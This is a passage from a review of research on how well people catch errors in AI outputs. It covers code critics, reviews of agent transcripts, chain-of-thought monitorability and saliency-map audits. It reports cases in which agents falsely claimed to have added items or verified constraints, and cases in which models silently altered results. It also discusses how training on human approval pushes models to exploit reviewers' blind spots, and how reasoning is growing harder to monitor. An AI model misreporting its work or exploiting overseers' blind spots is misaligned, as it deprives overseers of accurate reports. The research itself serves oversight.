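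Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that the researchers had trained to criticise answers, reviewed the same code. Both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The test was partly harder for the AI critics, because the people who inserted the bugs had to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries. It also favoured CriticGPT, whose training data consisted mostly of inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to missing knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

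The critics made more false complaints than people did, reporting trivial problems and bugs that did not exist. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, they made false complaints less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than people working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of people working alone.

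OpenAI reported in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that people who reviewed code with a model's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. The figure seems to come from a comparison in which contractors preferred the assisted review to an unassisted review of the same code 60.4% of the time. That comparison used bugs that someone had already caught, and it does not show how many more bugs the assisted reviewers found.

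CriticGPT also helped people find problems in ChatGPT's training data that an earlier rater had missed. Contractors reviewed answers that this rater had called flawless but in which CriticGPT had identified a problem. In 24% of cases, they decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may be because the contractors reviewed only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

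The critics did not significantly help contractors judge harder code. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, without running the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find ones that worked, but they gave the critics only one try at reviewing each, and the critics could not spot the bugs.

### Would more time, money or expertise help?

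Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to read 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary reading speed, so the limit probably raised the error rates. It cannot by itself explain why they rose after training, because it was the same before and after, though more time might have made the rise smaller.

Reviewers in the other experiments had more time and still missed many flaws. The labellers in the 2022 study had no time limit and missed 73% of the planted flaws when they worked alone. The contractors who spent 50 minutes on a review found fewer bugs than a critic did. People had designed those flaws to be hard to notice, so miss rates for ordinary flaws are probably lower.

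Spending 50 minutes on each output instead of two would raise the cost of the sample in the earlier example from $57,000 to $1.4 million, although more careful readers could manage with a smaller sample.

Higher pay looks less promising, because the readers Wen and colleagues hired already earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. At three minutes per judgment, that is $60 an hour for a reader who is always right and $30 for one who is always wrong.

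Expertise is the least tested part of the reply. Wen and colleagues did not compare reviewers of different skill, and McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform their critic models. Experts should do better where reviewers missed mistakes because they lacked knowledge. But experts have blind spots too, and training a model on their approval would create the same pressure to exploit those blind spots.

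The direct evidence on critics is mixed. They raised the detection rate for planted flaws from 27% to 45%, but they did not help with contest problems. They can also introduce consistent biases into the ratings, which further training might amplify.

### What holds for newer models

Newer models are often more accurate than the people who check them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 online participants. On 952 test questions, the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. On graduate-level science questions, people scored 44% and the model 68%, but on one of three sets about detecting deception, people did about as well as the model. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

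On questions where the model had little confidence, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), found that help made people worse at catching the model's errors. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The researchers chose material on which models did poorly, so these figures do not show that people match models in general.

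On items that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. With another method, in which Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in many of them, committees were right 21.8% of the time, against 36.2% without help. Accuracy rose on items that the models got right, so overall accuracy changed by only one or two percentage points. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and that other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop.

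The labellers in 2022 may have caught more flaws with help because of the kind of help they got. They saw a list of possible flaws, whereas the people in 2026 mostly saw proposed answers, which are easy to accept. Similarly, in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

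People still overlook plausible errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators relied on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations.

It is less certain how strongly training on human approval hides errors in current models. Wen and colleagues measured the effect in models that are old and small by current standards. The 2026 studies tested finished models, so their results do not separate the effect of training from the effect of greater ability. The mechanism does not depend on a model's size, but it should matter less where developers reward results that a computer can check.

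### When a computer check replaces reading

A striking case of such a check involves a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only source code for Lean, a system in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

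The code is 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Such a program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a confident tone or an invented citation does not affect the result.

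People still had to check that the code proved the right statement. The statement had long been part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. These precautions address a danger also present in RLHF, where a submission might exploit a weakness in its judge.

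The check established that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was correct before people could follow it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports a separate check of all 175,187 files and offers a draft guide for human readers. The 22 November version of the guide is 265 pages long and still assumes 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

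A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in place of human readers because the hypothesis has a short, exact statement that experts agreed on in advance. Most of what auditors want to know about a model has no such statement. Nobody has a formal definition of "flattering" or "misleading" that a program could apply to every reply, and whether medical advice is right depends on facts about the patient that no set of axioms contains. Xu and colleagues list subtle deception and the long-term consequences of an AI system's actions among the things that lack clear, verifiable solutions.

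Ordinary software is an intermediate case. Tests check a program automatically, but only on the inputs they contain, which is how faulty programs got past the reviewers in 2024. A formal proof can cover every input, but someone must first write down exactly what the program should do, and no machine check would catch a mistake in that specification.

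## Do people notice errors in an AI agent's record of its work?

Most tasks that people give to AI agents lack an exact specification that a computer could check, so somebody has to read the agent's transcript to find out whether it did the task properly. The transcript usually contains the user's request, the agent's plan, each action with the agent's written reasoning about it, what web pages and other tools returned, and a final summary.

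Suppose a family of four asks an agent how much they would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. The agent's plan may have only three steps, but the transcript beneath it lists every click and scroll, with screenshots. A careful reviewer first works out what a correct answer requires, such as the right price for each child's age. They then check each number against the screenshot from the action that supplied it. Finally, they ask what the agent assumed and what it failed to look up. This last step is the hardest, because the transcript has no entry for a page the agent never opened.

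An agent's mistakes are often easy to miss. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in 2,518 transcripts from software engineering, computer use and science. An agent rarely detected its first mistake, and the run continued while still looking correct.

An agent's record of checking its own work is weak evidence that the work is correct. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents tried to check their finished work in 99.5% of runs, but many wrong solutions passed. When a check indicated an error, it was right 93% of the time, so a reviewer can learn more from a failed check than from a passed one.

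*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, the transcript contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An attentive human reader could, in principle, have caught many of these errors.

### Three studies of people supervising a web agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice errors in an AI agent's record of its work. They ran three studies with 12 people each. The participants all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with AI agents. In the studies, they used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser.

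In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong final result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate the savings from aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

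In the failed pizza attempt, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, but it had added only two. The participant believed the log. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer.

These failure rates are for a person and an agent working together, so they do not measure how often people overlooked an error. Some participants noticed a problem but could not fix it, or did not mind it. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered this "probably good enough".

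In the second study, participants reviewed finished runs instead of supervising the agent, and judged whether its answers were correct. They used three shorter presentations in turn. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order, a "citation" design linked a short written account to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

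Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. But each design had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so some of these differences may come from the tasks. Participants also took the longest with the specification, at about nine minutes for a wrong answer.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked a specification to the full transcript. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

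| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when an error was caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread between individual results:

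g = c × (average with new interface − average with ordinary interface) / standard deviation

Participants who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation, about 62 seconds, and multiplying by 0.97 to correct for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the difference, gives an effect size of −0.65. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, regardless of sign.

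The new interface probably did not help people catch more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Correct judgments rose from 35 to 37 out of 48 only because participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary interface and none with the new one.

### What such small studies can show

The intervals in the table are wide. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. On standard assumptions, a study would need about 240 people to detect an effect of 0.18 reliably. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero, and that result is one of several comparisons and is based on only 11 missed errors per interface.

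The detection rate of 54% (13 out of 24) is also imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 72%. The estimate applies to employees of a technology company who aimed to finish each judgment in about five minutes. They could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

Twelve people are still enough to discover common difficulties. If a difficulty affects a quarter of users, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 12 will run into it. The most useful results of these studies are therefore the reasons participants gave for their mistakes.

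### Why a plausible process misleads people

Participants found the full transcripts long, repetitive and tiring, and several said they lost track when they came back to one. A summary solves this problem but leaves out the details where the errors occur. For example, an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price from a page, and a flowchart of the plan would not show the mistake.

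When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is poor evidence that an answer is right, because most wrong answers in these studies came from a slip or an unstated assumption within a sensible plan. Other participants accepted wrong answers because the interface showed evidence for every requirement they could think of.

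Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could not simply hide the agent's process, because participants also used it to find errors, for example when they noticed that the agent had skipped a step they would have taken. Some found the specification hard to follow without seeing the process. Participants went back to the original transcript eight times when using the specification, four times when using the flowchart and twice when using the citations.

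The researchers wrote the new interface's checklist by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, while missing errors elsewhere.

A correct answer does not show that the process was sound. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that gave the right essay title but falsely claimed to have verified every constraint independently. Someone who checks only the answer would approve this run, and might later trust the same claim when the answer is wrong.

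### How human validation can overstate reliability

Researchers who study thousands of transcripts usually label them automatically and have people check a sample. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited such labels and were unusually open about how their own human review worked.

AI models worked on school arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Simple programs called detectors then labelled each transcript by whether the final answer was right, whether the model recovered from a calculator error, whether the error affected the answer, and whether the model checked its work.

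One author reviewed 90 of the 180 transcripts from a pilot experiment, with the automatic labels in view. For 67 of them, this reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. The reviewer's labels matched those from the detector for correct answers in 67 out of 67 cases, but all of those matches came from one-step confirmations.

The verification detector also seemed respectable, with agreement on 67 of 81 transcripts, or 83%. But its Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.29. The counts in the paper show why:

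| | Reviewer: verified | Reviewer: not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: verified | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Detector: not verified | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

Verification was rare, so most of the transcripts on which the detector and the reviewer agreed contained none. When the detector reported verification, the reviewer agreed in only 4 of 16 cases. A program that always answered "not verified" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. The 12 false reports all occurred because the detector counted any repeated calculation as verification, even if the model was stuck in a loop.

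Two other people then labelled 40 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing any labels. Their labels matched those of the detector for correct answers in every case, so the one-step confirmations had not hidden a problem there. The recovery detector had agreed with the first reviewer all 19 times, but its kappa was 0.32 with one blind annotator and 0.64 with the other. Hiding the labels may explain only part of this drop, because the first reviewer had chosen which transcripts to read, and the team had improved the detector using some of those transcripts.

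The blind annotators agreed with each other about verification no better than the detector had agreed with the first reviewer (kappa 0.29). The detector is crude, but people also don't share a clear idea of what counts as verification in a transcript, so no single reviewer's labels can be treated as the right answer.

Better-defined questions may help reviewers agree. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in simulated office jobs, specified in advance what each agent had to do or avoid. Pairs of reviewers working independently agreed on 90.4% of these points, with a kappa of 0.61. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

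*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives more direct evidence that visible labels influence reviewers. Crowdworkers labelled quotations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The researchers scored GPT-4 against the crowd's labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels. GPT-4 scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, 0.32 higher than against labels from people who had not. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the crowd's labels. The labels were subjective, and the effect is probably smaller for questions with a clear answer.

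### Does written reasoning show what the model did?

A transcript can also mislead a reviewer who reads every line, because the model may not have written down what it did. Adeniji and colleagues found that models often replaced a wrong calculator result with another value without repeating the calculation or mentioning a problem. Depending on the model, this happened in 10% to 85% of the calculator errors whose effect the researchers could trace. The reader sees one number in the calculator's output and a different one in the next line.

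Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This reasoning is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the result, but often it does not. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The paper itself found unfaithful reasoning in more everyday cases, including some in which the reasoning left out important parts of the model's decision.

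People are also poor at seeing which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from two models' reasoning about simple maths problems and let the models continue. If a later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the one they removed. They asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The most popular answer was right for about 40% of the questions.

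One problem concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the restatement of the problem, which a reader might expect. Losing the restatement made no difference because the model could still read the distance in the original question. The test shows that people misjudge how a model uses its text, but an auditor checking whether an agent planned something harmful has a different and perhaps easier task.

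*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether a model's reasoning helps people judge answers they cannot check themselves. High-school graduates saw difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning is public. Half of the answers were wrong, and each of the groups below had 25 people.

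| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Argument that the answer is correct | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The full reasoning made people more willing to accept correct answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for the one-sided argument, which made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. People shown arguments for and against rejected wrong answers most often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. The result does fit the 2022 summary experiment, in which a list of possible flaws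 helped people find more flaws.

### Imperfect reasoning can still help a monitor

A model's reasoning can be useful even if it is an incomplete account of the computation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation of one answer improves the accuracy of predictions about its answers to similar questions. The paper reports that explanations help, although the predictors were other AI models, not people.

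In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test separately whether reasoning is faithful and whether a monitor can use it to detect a given behaviour. In one experiment, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, although seven analyses of the model's internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In another, the model's internal activity contained signs of a security flaw, but a monitor did no better than always giving the most common answer.

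*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from many organisations, similarly argued that monitoring written reasoning misses some misbehaviour but is promising enough to use alongside other methods. It also warned that the ability to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile.

That warning now looks justified. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what three leading developers had published by October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra could be monitored through its reasoning, and said the model could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

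The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, also reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than its researchers expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

Outside reviewers have a further difficulty, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original text. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified third parties access to the original. They acknowledge that developers have reasons not to, since competitors could use the text to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

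## Do highlighted inputs show people what a model relies on?

A model's written reasoning can leave out whatever determined its answer. A saliency map is instead calculated from how the model's output responds to its input, so it also works for image classifiers, which write no reasoning. A person still has to judge whether the highlighted parts of the input are a sensible basis for the answer. Researchers have found real faults this way, but people did much worse in controlled experiments.

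### How a saliency map is computed

A classifier gives each possible label a score. Many saliency methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if one input value changed slightly and the others stayed the same. The method called gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the value itself:

relevance of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the score and xᵢ is the value of input i. Suppose a toy classifier that detects horses takes three numbers and computes its score as 3 × watermark + 1 × outline − 0.4 × grass.

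| Input | Value | Gradient | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of watermark | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Horse-like outline | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Amount of grass | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The three relevances add up to the score, 3.6, and most of it comes from the watermark. For a real photograph, the inputs are the colour values of the pixels, and the computer displays the relevances as a picture.

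Gradients can mislead because a neural network is not a simple sum. Suppose the watermark raises the score only until its strength reaches 0.5. At a strength of 1 the gradient is zero, so the map would show the watermark as irrelevant, although removing it would lower the score by 1.5. Integrated gradients, another method, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and here it gives the correct answer of 1.5. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Different methods can therefore produce different maps of the same decision.

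### How LIME explains one decision

LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only black-box access. It explains one decision by fitting a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs:

1. A program divides the image into patches.
2. It makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy.
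3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a model that assigns one number to each of a few patches and adds up the numbers of those that are visible.
5. It highlights the patches with the largest positive numbers.

The fit minimises the weighted error

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

where f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's prediction, D(z) is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

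Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a wolf. Greying out the animal's face lowers the probability to 85%, greying out the snow lowers it to 20%, and greying out both lowers it to 15%. The simple model that fits these outputs assigns 0.70 to the snow and 0.05 to the face, so LIME would highlight the snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough that they knew which words mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. They also describe cases where it must fail. For example, no set of image patches can explain why a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro". In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one decision by a large image network.

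### Faults that people found with highlights

The best-known evidence for such explanations is an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image.

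They showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. The classifier was right in eight cases and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's highlights.

| | Before highlights | After highlights |
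|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large improvement, but the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the highlights, and a second look at the same ten photographs may have helped by itself. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Nearly half of the students had already thought of the snow before they saw any highlights.

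A second experiment used a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right 94% of the time on its test set. LIME's highlights showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57% of the time. Crowdworkers with no training in machine learning then looked at highlighted posts and marked words that the classifier should ignore. After three rounds, totaling just under 11 minutes of work, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites.

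Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that an image classifier relied on a watermark to recognize horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs carried this source tag, usually in a lower corner, and researchers had overlooked it for almost a decade. The classifier's saliency maps were brightest on the tag. When the team cut the tag out, the classifier's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse".

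This classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network. A neural network trained on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider. But the maps also revealed odd behaviour in a neural network that played a pinball video game. They marked the flippers as irrelevant, and when the researchers watched the games, they saw the network scoring by nudging the table.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% of those from another, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from both systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from them but only 0.815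 on X-rays from the third.

The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from the first two systems. Its maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. These maps do not prove that the pneumonia detector used the token, since they came from a different network. Covering the token would not have stopped a network from identifying the hospital. In a sample of 100 X-rays from one hospital system, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

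DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used similar explanation methods on networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*). These factors included side markers, annotations and image borders, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*.

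Discoveries of natural faults like these cannot show what share of faults inspection catches, but one missed fault was discovered by chance. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object in their collection without noticing that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the borders of the image. The network needed square inputs, so a program filled in the edges of each photograph, usually with plain blue for aeroplanes. They found the fault only after another program grouped maps with similar patterns, which let them examine a few groups instead of every map.

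### People judging models with known faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps for four breeds at a time, and rated whether the model was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

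The researchers tested five conditions: a sound model, a model whose last layer had random weights, a model trained on random labels, a sound model tested on breeds missing from its training data, and a model with a spurious correlation. To create the spurious correlation, they placed each breed on its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a motorway for pugs. Each participant saw maps from three methods. The table gives the average ratings for the two most important conditions.

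| Type of map | Sound model | Model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants rated the faulty model well below the sound one with the first two types of map, but slightly above it with integrated gradients. The faulty model's median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants recommended it for sale, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people did not convincingly reject it.

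The maps did show evidence of the problem. In a separate test on a classifier of birds and dogs, all 15 methods that the researchers tried marked the planted background as relevant. In the rating task, most participants said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject the model.

Participants rejected the models with the other three faults much more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds probably made few visible errors, because participants saw its predictions for photographs with the same backgrounds as in training. An auditor most needs an explanation when errors are this hard to see. But everyone in the study saw maps, so it does not show how much worse people would have done without them. The strange backgrounds may themselves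 have made some participants suspicious.

### When nobody has named the fault

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a group without explanations and tested whether knowing what to look for mattered. They randomly assigned 200 people to two groups and told only one group that the model might rely on spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5.

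The study compared SmoothGrad maps with two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a label depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, that the user defines with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a decision. The control condition showed only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
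|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who had not been told about spurious signals, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. The drop was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Influence functions also lowered the rating of the sound model to 3, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the two models apart. Only people who had been told about spurious signals and used TCAV rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2.

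The title's word "ineffective" is therefore somewhat too strong for SmoothGrad and TCAV, which did move ratings in the right direction. But when an audit is used to decide whether to release a model, a neutral verdict on a faulty model would often amount to missing the fault.

People can struggle to find a model's mistakes even when they have an exact explanation of how it works. Adebayo and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people tried to identify the mistakes of a linear model that predicted house prices. The model multiplied each feature of a house by a fixed number and added up the results. Participants could see these numbers, which fully specify how the model calculates a price, but still found it hard to debug.

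### Why discoveries and experiments disagree

#### Knowing what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to differences in what users already suspect. In their view, highlights can confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the user has thought of it beforehand. The user must choose an image that contains the signal, because the map can't highlight it otherwise, and request the map for the label associated with that signal.

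Whether people see a revealing picture depends partly on luck. If a fifth of horse pictures carry a tag, someone who looks at ten at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only one in 500 carries it, the chance is 2%. The husky experiment avoided this problem because every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow, and the ten test photographs included both of the revealing mistakes.

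The researchers who made the real discoveries also had advantages over participants in the two rating studies, who saw fixed sets of images and had to give a verdict. The researchers could spend as long as they liked on an odd map, look through the training data and alter images to test an idea.

A visible object is also much easier to recognise than other kinds of signal. In tests without people, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to judge a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, using either a hospital tag or a blurred background as a shortcut. They scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map of the shortcut, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. Maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the model that relied on the tag, and between 0.13 and 0.21 for the one that relied on the blurred background.

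Zech and colleagues found a real signal of this kind. One department stored its X-rays with inverted colours, and a network could tell that department's images from another's without error. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images themselves. A map that highlights a region does not show which property of the region matters, so it could easily have failed to reveal the inversion.

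#### Generalising from a few pictures

A saliency map explains one decision, but an auditor wants to know how the model behaves in general. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, measured how badly generalizing from individual explanations can go wrong. They examined a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and used a method called SHAP to score each word's relevance between −1 and 1.

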